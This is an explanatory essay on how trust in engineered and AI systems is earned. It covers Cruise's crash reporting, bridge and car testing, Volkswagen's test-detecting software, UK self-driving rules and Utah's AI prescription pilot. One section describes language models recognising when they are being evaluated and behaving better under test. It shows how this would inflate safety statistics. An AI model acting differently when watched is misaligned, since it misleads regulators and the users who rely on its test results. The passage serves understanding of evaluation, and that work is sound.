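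Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse. The agency requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the senior staff who reviewed it did not add this detail. In its follow-up report on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It added the dragging on 3 November, after GM, its majority owner, urged it to.

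The DMV and Cruise disagree about what DMV officials saw. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered which video they played said it was the full one, though playback was interrupted, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of the engineer's computer did not settle this. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV that its car had dragged the woman. When the video played properly for city officials that afternoon, they noticed the second movement and asked about it.

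Cruise's treatment of reporters is harder to blame on a bad connection. On the morning of 3 October, senior leaders considered correcting the public statement but decided not to. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" account into the afternoon, when senior members of the press team knew it was false. Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to respond.

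Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the video the same day. This is reasonable for the first briefings, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the omission afterwards. One employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

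### The suspension, the penalties and the end of the service

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers in driverless cars and to test cars without a driver. It suspended the passenger permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It then paused its driverless service in every city and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

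The utilities commission opened its own case, which could have led to a $1.5 million fine. Cruise offered $75,000 instead, as Fortune (2024) reported.

On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order (a binding settlement) over the incomplete reports. Cruise had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, file regular reports and meet with the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.

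On 14 November, prosecutors announced that Cruise would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), which lets it avoid prosecution if it keeps to the terms.

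The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. The charge concerned a written report whose flaws the law firm had attributed to weak supervision and a misunderstanding of the rules. Companies may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, but prosecutors had powers that a law firm working for Cruise did not, and Cruise accepted their account.

GM stopped funding the taxi service on 10 December 2024. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

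### Why dishonesty damages trust differently from a mistake

Honesty, the main part of integrity, matters here because regulators depend on companies for much of their evidence about how well the cars drive. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A single failure in a long record is little evidence of how well the cars drive overall, even if it exposes a specific fault. But Cruise supplied that record, so officials who doubted its account of the crash also had reason to doubt its mileage and injury figures.

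Suppose a regulator thinks a company is 90% likely to be candid and 10% likely to be secretive. A candid company accidentally leaves out an embarrassing fact 1% of the time, while a secretive company leaves it out 50% of the time. If the regulator discovers one such omission, the chance that the company is secretive rises to about 85%. Ten complete reports about trivial scrapes would not lower it much, because even a secretive company has no reason to hide those. A patient who sees a program misread a scan can regain confidence more easily, because each correct reading is some evidence of skill.

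These figures are invented, and the result depends on how often honest companies make such omissions. Luu, who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies. If so, the omission is weaker evidence about Cruise in particular, but regulators should trust the whole industry less.

Some of Cruise's other reports also had gaps. In the consent order with NHTSA, the company stated that it had reviewed all its earlier crash reports and amended four to add necessary details about the driving system's role or performance. Until then, officials had been relying on incomplete reports, though this doesn't prove that anyone had hidden those details.

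### When apologies and denials repair trust

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested how people can repair trust after being accused of incompetence or dishonesty. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules, and others heard that the accountant had broken them on purpose. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising repaired trust better than denial when the accusation was incompetence, but denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty.

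One explanation is that people expect skills to improve but see a dishonest act as a sign of lasting character. Apologizing for a mistake suggests that the person will learn from it, but apologizing for a lie confirms the dishonesty, which a denial would leave in some doubt. In a second experiment, however, participants later saw evidence of guilt or innocence, and when it pointed to guilt, an earlier apology worked better than an earlier denial.

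Cruise's first public response to the suspension was closer to a denial than an apology. Its blog post of 24 October acknowledged the dragging but claimed that the company had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. In January 2024, Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's findings and said that it "fell woefully short" (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Those findings mostly described bad judgement, for which an apology should help. Ten months later, Cruise's admission about the false report made its failure look more like dishonesty.

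The experiments are only a rough guide to what regulators will do, because an official, unlike someone judging a job interview, can demand documents and withhold a permit. The experiments also measured whether trust recovered, not whether it should have, and when a guilty person's denial works, people trust someone they shouldn't.

### How much the case proves

The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permit for the driving error alone, even if the company had given a full and prompt account. The error was serious, and other Cruise cars could have made it too. The department listed it as the first ground for suspension.

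There is still good evidence that the omission mattered. Cruise employees recalled a DMV official saying that the company had "misled" the department, and a highway patrol official saying that Cruise had a duty to share information even if officials did not ask for it. Both federal penalties were for Cruise's reports rather than its driving. But this evidence does not measure the effect on public trust. KQED noted that public opposition had been growing before the suspension and that there had been several other recent crashes.

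The end of the service is even weaker evidence. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that Tesla was by then the only US carmaker still pursuing robotaxis. The suspension probably made Cruise's finances worse, but GM might have closed the service anyway.

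No comparison isolates the effect of honesty with regulators on whether a company keeps its permits. Waymo kept its permits in 2023 and continued operating after it reported hitting a child in 2026, but neither case involved a car dragging an injured person.

### What would have kept the regulators' confidence

Cruise could have started each briefing by saying that its car had driven about 20 feet with the woman underneath, and that the company did not yet know why. When the video failed, staff could have described the part that was not shown and sent the file to every agency that day. Engineers presented a detailed analysis to senior leaders around noon on 3 October, and Cruise could then have called the regulators and corrected its statement to the press.

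Cruise also needed better organisation to be candid with regulators. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the remote assistance team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team had to work it out for itself hours later. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report.

Cruise's engineers and safety staff also asked on 3 October whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data did not justify a pause. A costly, voluntary pause would have been better evidence of good intent than a promise to cooperate.

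All this might not have saved the permit, but it would have given the DMV more reason to believe Cruise when the company said it had fixed the fault. Regulators could also depend less on a company's candour by requiring it to send them the complete footage of any serious crash within a day.

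## Bridges and crash-tested cars: what engineering trust rests on, and how far it carries over to AI

Cruise's regulators had to judge a machine largely from what its maker told them. Someone driving over a bridge seems better placed, even though she probably doesn't know who designed it and has never seen the calculations. She is nearly always right to rely on it. Engineers and regulators have spent more than a century giving people good grounds to rely first on bridges and later on cars. Some of their methods would also work for a program that drives a taxi or reads a scan, but others depend on properties of steel that software lacks.

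### Why a bridge's motives don't matter

Engineers understand the physics of a bridge well enough to predict how it will behave under loads that nobody has tried. For example, a steel beam that can hold 40 tonnes can also hold 30. A design code specifies which loads to plan for, such as traffic, wind and the bridge's own weight, and engineers add a safety margin by making the bridge stronger than those loads require.

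The right margin depends on how much strength and load can vary. Two beams made to the same drawing differ slightly, and nobody knows in advance the heaviest traffic jam a bridge will ever carry. Engineers combine these uncertainties in a number called the reliability index, or β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength variance + load variance)

Suppose a beam's strength averages 200 units and the heaviest load it will face averages 100. Suppose also that the two vary independently and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 20. The gap between strength and load then averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3. Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation gives a reliability index, β, of about 3.5. The beam fails only if the gap falls below zero, which is 3.5 standard deviations below its average, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10,000.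 The engineers who wrote the current US code for highway bridges aimed for a β of about 3.5.

Better quality control can also raise β. If it halved the standard deviation of the beam's strength to 10, β would rise to about 4.5 and the chance of failure would fall to about 4 in a million. To get the same result by adding steel, the engineer would have to make the beam about 13% stronger on average. The same margin therefore makes failure less likely when engineers know more precisely how strong their materials are.

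The calculation covers only the loads that engineers include. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and hit a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. Extra strength for heavier traffic would not have helped, because a ship pushing sideways on a pier is a different kind of load.

Other people check a bridge designer's work. In the United States, a licensed engineer takes responsibility for the design and a public authority reviews it. Inspectors then examine the bridge, generally at least every two years, for cracks, corrosion and damage to the foundations.

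### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell on a crowd and killed 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year. The connections between the upper walkway's beams and the rods that held them up were too weak. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) concluded that neither the materials nor the workmanship had played a significant role.

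The original drawings showed six long rods running from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway beneath it. Each walkway would have passed its weight directly to the rods. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. If two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands must hold twice as much. In the same way, the new rods doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections.

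The investigators estimated from a television crew's videotape that about 63 people were on the two walkways. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying only 31% of the load that a connection meeting the city's building code should have been able to bear. The original design also broke the code, with about 60% of the required strength, but the investigators concluded that it would have held.

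In the earlier example, doubling the load from 100 to 200 makes it equal to the beam's average strength. β falls to zero, and the chance of failure rises from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The Hyatt engineers could have found a similar problem by calculation. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals inferred that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, had not made the calculations needed to judge whether the new arrangement was sound.

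He had several chances to do so. When a technician at his firm asked about the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect testified that Duncan had assured him the new arrangement was safe. The firm's procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but the firm approved the fabricator's drawings without one.

The atrium roof then collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid the engineers to check the design of the whole atrium. Jack Gillum, who ran the firm, promised that he "would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that it had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory.

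The hotel guests' safety depended on the steel and on whether two engineers, Duncan and Gillum, had done their work and told the truth about it. The engineers failed in both competence and integrity, and their false assurances were worse than the original mistake because they removed a chance to correct it.

The state licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision. The engineers had argued that the fabricator customarily designs such connections. The court disagreed, saying Missouri law required "professional accountability by a specific individual certified engineer", which Gillum had accepted by putting his seal on the plans. It also held that the engineers had breached their duty whether or not the walkways ever fell, which lets a board act against careless checking before anyone dies.

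A licence cannot guarantee careful work, though. City officials had approved the original plans, and the contractor and architect had also stamped the fabricator's drawings. All these checks failed, possibly because each person assumed someone else had done the calculation.

### How regulators test cars

Car safety depends on rules set before cars are sold and recalls afterwards. In the United States, NHTSA writes the standards and each carmaker certifies that its own cars meet them. One standard requires a car to protect its occupants when it hits a solid barrier at up to 35 mph, and limits the forces measured in the heads and chests of crash-test dummies. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. European countries instead require an official body to approve each type of car before it goes on sale, a system called type approval.

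Engineers can learn about a million cars by destroying a few because the others have nearly the same steel and welds, and because the metal will crumple on a road much as it does in a laboratory. Even with cars, a good result may not apply far beyond the test. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, took seven small SUVs that had its top rating for a driver's-side crash and repeated the crash on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the top rating there. Some carmakers had strengthened the side that the institute tested, though none had cheated.

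Modern cars also depend on electronics, which can fail without any visible damage. The main safety standard for these electronics is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and grade each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the driver could cope. A sudden loss of steering at high speed would get the strictest grade, for which the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation.

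ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but driving software can be dangerous without one. A camera and computer may work as designed while the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Carmakers who follow a companion standard, ISO 21448, search for such situations and reduce the risk. This is sensible, but the risk from situations nobody has thought of is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a chip.

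### Cars that detected the test

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still. The software recognised a test from signals such as steering position, speed and engine running time, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it ran them at reduced strength, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

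Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy because they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have exposed it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted what it had done. It pleaded guilty to US charges in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Testing had relied on the assumption that a product behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which is always true of a beam. European regulators have since added emissions tests on public roads, which make it harder for software to tell a test from ordinary driving and leave regulators less dependent on the carmaker's honesty.

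### AI that behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software deliberately. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules engineers write, so it could come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that advanced language models can sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, and that this can affect what they do.

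One possible explanation is that tests look different from ordinary use. A typical safety test might describe an invented company and give the model an obvious opportunity to break a rule. If developers reward good behaviour in many such tests, the model may learn to behave well specifically in that kind of scenario. A regulator who trusted the result would then be misled much as Volkswagen's regulators were, even if the model had no intent to deceive.

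An AI that recognised only some of its tests would still undermine the statistics. Suppose a health chatbot passes 3,000 safety tests without giving a dangerous answer. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death, this would normally give 95% confidence that it gives dangerous answers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But if it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well on those, only the other 300 give information about ordinary use, and they support a limit of only 1 in 100. The tester would not know which 300 they were, and would probably publish the figure of 1 in 1,000.

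These findings concern language models and are not evidence that driving software does the same. Waymo's crash record also avoids the problem because it comes from ordinary trips. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be for outside doctors to check a sample of real conversations, with the users' permission. Developers could also build tests from real conversations to make the tests harder to recognise, though a model might still spot some.

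### Bridge, car and learned system compared

The table compares typical cases. A program that does nothing but read chest scans is closer to a car than a general chatbot is.

| | Bridge | Crash-tested car | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stated loads, such as traffic and wind | Stated crashes and injury limits | Often a set of examples and a broad aim, such as "give helpful answers" |
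| Margin | Extra strength, in the same units as the load | Crumple zones, airbags and backup parts | Caution, such as slowing down or referring a doubtful scan to a doctor |
| Failure modes | Mostly known, such as overload, corrosion and floods | Mostly known for the body, less so for the software | Many come to light only in use, and some are unlike human mistakes |
| Change after approval | Slow and visible | Small, apart from software updates | A company can replace the whole system overnight |
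| Behaviour under test | The same as in use | The same in a crash, but software can differ | May differ without anyone intending it |
| Dependence on the maker's honesty | Moderate, since outsiders can inspect the bridge and redo the calculations | Higher, though regulators can buy a car and test it | High, since the company usually holds the training data and records of failures |

The first two rows are the hardest to fix. A bridge engineer can measure how far a load is from the limit, and a slightly heavier lorry bends the bridge only slightly more. A learned system may respond very differently to a slightly different situation. In 2018, researchers led by Kevin Eykholt got an image-recognition program to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few black and white stickers on it. The program was not driving a car, and newer ones are probably harder to fool, but the result shows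 that a program can read two similar images correctly and still misread a third. There is also no obvious unit for measuring how far the stickers were from being safe.

Developers can still build in caution. A driving system can slow down when its view is blocked, and in the Swedish mammography trial, two radiologists read the scans that the software scored as most suspicious. Backups also help, but only if they don't fail together. If two scan readers each miss 5% of tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one tumour in 400. Two programs trained on the same scans may miss nearly all the same tumours, in which case the second adds very little.

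Changes after approval matter because evidence of safety applies to a particular version. A bridge inspector would notice if someone replaced the beams, but a hospital may not notice that a supplier has updated its program. One remedy is to agree on permitted changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI submit a plan that describes future updates and how they will test each one, so they don't need a new approval every time.

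### Safety cases and staged release

A bridge code can set numerical limits because engineers know what to measure. Where they don't, regulators can ask the maker for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, takes this approach and leaves the company to justify its own measures of safety.

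Suppose a hospital wants to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with a program. Its overall claim is that women will be at least as safe as before. This depends on several smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program finds as many cancers as the radiologist it replaces | A randomised trial |
| It does so for the women this hospital screens | A test on the hospital's own past scans, by age and ethnic group |
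| The remaining radiologist catches its mistakes | An exercise in which some of the program's suggestions are deliberately wrong |
| Staff will notice if an update makes it worse | Monthly checks against later diagnoses |

Writing the argument out like this makes gaps easier to see. A hospital with an excellent trial but no evidence for the third claim would know that automation bias could undo much of the benefit. The patient with a shadow on her chest scan could not check the argument herself, but an independent reviewer could check it for her.

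The United Nations has adopted the same approach for driverless cars. Its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). At an earlier session, Japan's representative explained that the draft rules relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also submit their safety management to audits and fit each car with a device that records safety data. Such a recorder would have made Cruise's regulators less dependent on a stalling video call, provided they could get the data without the company's help.

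The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to find the system safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. A public review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who looks for evidence against it and is free to reject it.

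Staged release limits the harm while that evidence accumulates. A company might start with a few cars on quiet streets, with a person ready to take over, and expand only if the results are good. Drug companies similarly test new drugs on small groups before large ones. The method works best when failures are easy to see, as crashes are. A man who stays at home because a chatbot told him his chest pain was indigestion may never connect that advice with any harm that follows, so the developer of a health chatbot would learn little from a slow release unless someone followed up with the users.

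### The "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the UK government's *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). British courts already judge human drivers by this standard, so the public may accept it more easily than a new one.

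The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out the government's draft principles. Under the draft, any comparison with people should use British drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who obey the rules. This is a higher standard than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for drivers who meet this standard, which was also a problem for Waymo's benchmark.

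Partly for reasons like this, the department decided against a numerical target. It also expects British trials to be too small to show whether a company had met one. Suppose a pilot has 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. At the human crash rate on the American streets where Waymo operates, the fleet would have to drive for more than seven years without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. About five months without an injury of any kind would be enough to show the same for injury crashes, so a pilot could still provide useful evidence.

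The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around children. People in the department's public workshops also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. Examiners can check behaviour before a car goes into service, but a test that works for people may not work for software. Britain's practical driving test lasts only about 40 minutes because an examiner can assume a lot about any adult who passes, including that someone who brakes for a pedestrian will also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. Nobody can safely assume this of a learned system, so its test has to cover much more.

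Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and the department worried that trying to define one would delay safer cars. The wording of the standard probably matters less than what happens after approval. The Act requires ministers to report every year on whether the vehicles are meeting the standard, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. British prosecutors would therefore not have to adapt a general law to a case like Cruise's.

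The Act also restricts who may market a vehicle as self-driving. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and stop watching the road, or distrust them and switch them off. A reliable label would help people judge how far to trust a system.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. One part of the Act took effect early, on 15 May 2026, and lets companies apply for permits to run driverless taxis and buses. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes this as a pilot whose results will help shape the later rules, so Britain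 is introducing both its regulations and its self-driving cars in stages.

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator had completed even the first stage of a permit application in London by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under an ordinary private hire licence, with a human in the driver's seat who remains legally responsible. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses as robotaxis prepare* reports that Freenow, Lyft's taxi app, hopes to offer fully driverless rides as early as 2027.

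Transport for London must consent before any driverless service starts in the city. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the elected members of the London Assembly Transport Committee were unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complicated roads. Their doubt is reasonable, much like a patient asking whether a program's trials included people like her. The draft principles address it by requiring designs and comparisons that suit local conditions, but only evidence from driving in London can settle it.

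### Whether AI is where bridges once were

People crossed bridges for thousands of years before anyone could calculate the forces in them, and engineers learned a lot from collapses. In 1879, the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm and killed everyone on the train crossing it. Its designer had made no specific allowance for wind, and British authorities soon required one. In 1940, a moderate wind twisted the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State until it broke, and engineers began testing models of large bridges in wind tunnels. The United States introduced national inspection standards after the Silver Bridge fell into the Ohio River in 1967 and killed 46 people. Society might have had very few bridges if it had demanded today's level of assurance from the start, and it may now be asking too much of AI.

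The objection is partly right. A long record of success can justify reliance even when nobody can explain it, as it did for travellers crossing a Roman arch that had stood for centuries. Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence of this sort. But unlike the arch, a company's software keeps changing, and the record counts for less after each major change.

Lessons from collapses also carried over well from one bridge to the next. Wind pushes on every bridge in much the same way, so a rule written after the Tay disaster protected people on all later bridges. But a developer who retrains an AI model to correct a mistake may not know why the model made it, and may create a different mistake elsewhere. The Tay disaster also involved only one bridge, whereas a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of places at once, as Waymo's school bus recall showed.

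Learning from accidents is slow, too. Sixty years separated the Tay and Tacoma Narrows collapses. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN's draft rules for automated driving took about ten years to finalise. AI companies may release several generations of a model in that time, and many people would use a faulty system before the rules addressed the fault.

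Developers can preserve some lessons by recording every known failure and testing each new version against all of them before release. This will not reveal new faults, but it should stop old ones from returning unnoticed. Bridge engineers could also study each other's failures, because a collapsed bridge is hard to hide. A chatbot's bad advice can easily go unnoticed outside the company that runs it, so other developers will learn from it only if that company has to report it.

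## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah: who answers when the machine decides

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for residents, eventually without a doctor deciding each one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. US law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such rules aside for one company for a limited time while it collects evidence, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Utah made regular reporting a condition of Doctronic's exemption.

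### What the AI may renew and who checks it

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for the renewals. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers a chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The software also looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a national database. If the renewal fits the software's guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a prescription for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.

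The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass the case to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) describes a reporter who tried to renew a normally eligible prescription but was refused and sent to a video consultation.

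The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, says the list also excludes injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the list even though the same memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

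Doctors check less as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, afterwards |

One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients overall. The difference matters for uncommon drugs. The 192 drugs on the list fall into nine categories, and the category for blood thinners and related drugs contains five. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, only about 7 of the first 250 would be for one of those five. If doctors found no serious mistakes in those seven, we could be 95% confident only that the AI makes such mistakes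 in fewer than 35% of these cases. If they found none in 250 reviews in the category, the limit would be about 1.2%.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Doctronic claimed at launch that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company's own scientists had studied 500 remote urgent-care consultations and found that the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of them, and its main diagnosis in 81%. The study didn't measure renewals. Treating a new sore throat takes different skills from noticing that a drug someone has taken for years no longer suits her.

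The first figures on renewals came out in May and cover five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main results.

| AI's decision | Share of cases | Reviewing doctor agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | 91% |
| Pass the case to a doctor | 28% | 69% |

The reviewing doctor agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases overall, and many of the disagreements were harmless. When doctors disagreed with the AI's decision to pass on a case, they thought it had been too cautious. When they disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information first, such as a lab result.

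A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and approved most of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This count is generous because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. Nobody checked how many of the first doctors' approvals a second doctor would have questioned.

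The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had not asked about. Patients may leave out more when they write to a chatbot, as the Würzburg researchers found. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so a doctor had approved every renewal. The safety record is therefore reassuring about the AI and its reviewers together, but it doesn't show how the AI would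 do alone.

### Why patients trust a stranger in a white coat

Patients rarely ask a new doctor about his exam results, and several sociologists have explained why they don't need to. In *Trust and Power* (1979), Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in people from trust in systems. For example, someone who accepts a banknote must trust the currency but not the stranger who hands it over.

Lynne Zucker's *Production of Trust* (1986) describes how such confidence grew in the US economy between 1840 and 1920. People had relied on past dealings with each other, or on a shared family or ethnic background. As migration brought more strangers together, people relied more on formal guarantees such as professional licences and insurance.

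Anthony Giddens added in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that people still meet these systems through individuals, at what he called access points. A calm, courteous doctor reassures patients about medicine as well as about herself.

If this is right, a patient's trust in a new doctor depends heavily on licensing, liability, professional duty and complaint procedures, even if she never thinks about them. These also help address the worry about good intent, because she cannot see whether the doctor cares about her but knows he has a lot to lose if he treats her carelessly. A chatbot can copy a good doctor's manner, but it has no career to lose, so someone else in the pilot must have a reason to be careful.

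### Licensing

A doctor must pass exams before treating patients alone, and a board can take away the doctor's licence. For the AI that renews prescriptions, Utah uses a contract instead. The state may cancel it at any time and for any reason, which is a quicker sanction than most doctors face. But the contract has no equivalent of the exams. It lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors check its work less.

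Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The first phase partly meets this objection because it tests the AI on real patients under supervision. The test would be more convincing if it had a pass mark and reviewers who didn't work for the company being tested.

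Utah's medical licensing board had no part in the decision. Doctronic promised in its proposal to share its results with the board, but the board's chair, Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

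The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' continued approval is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the later phases, when most patients would get a renewal that no doctor had seen.

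The state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats and at least one other from the list, and the office has formed a working group with the board. In its May memo, the office proposed extra checks for several drugs. Patients taking certain blood thinners, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

Doctronic's AI also lacks federal approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, told reporters that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. They regard their AI as practising medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a device. That view may suit the company, but a patient could reasonably expect somebody to test the AI, whether as a device or as a doctor.

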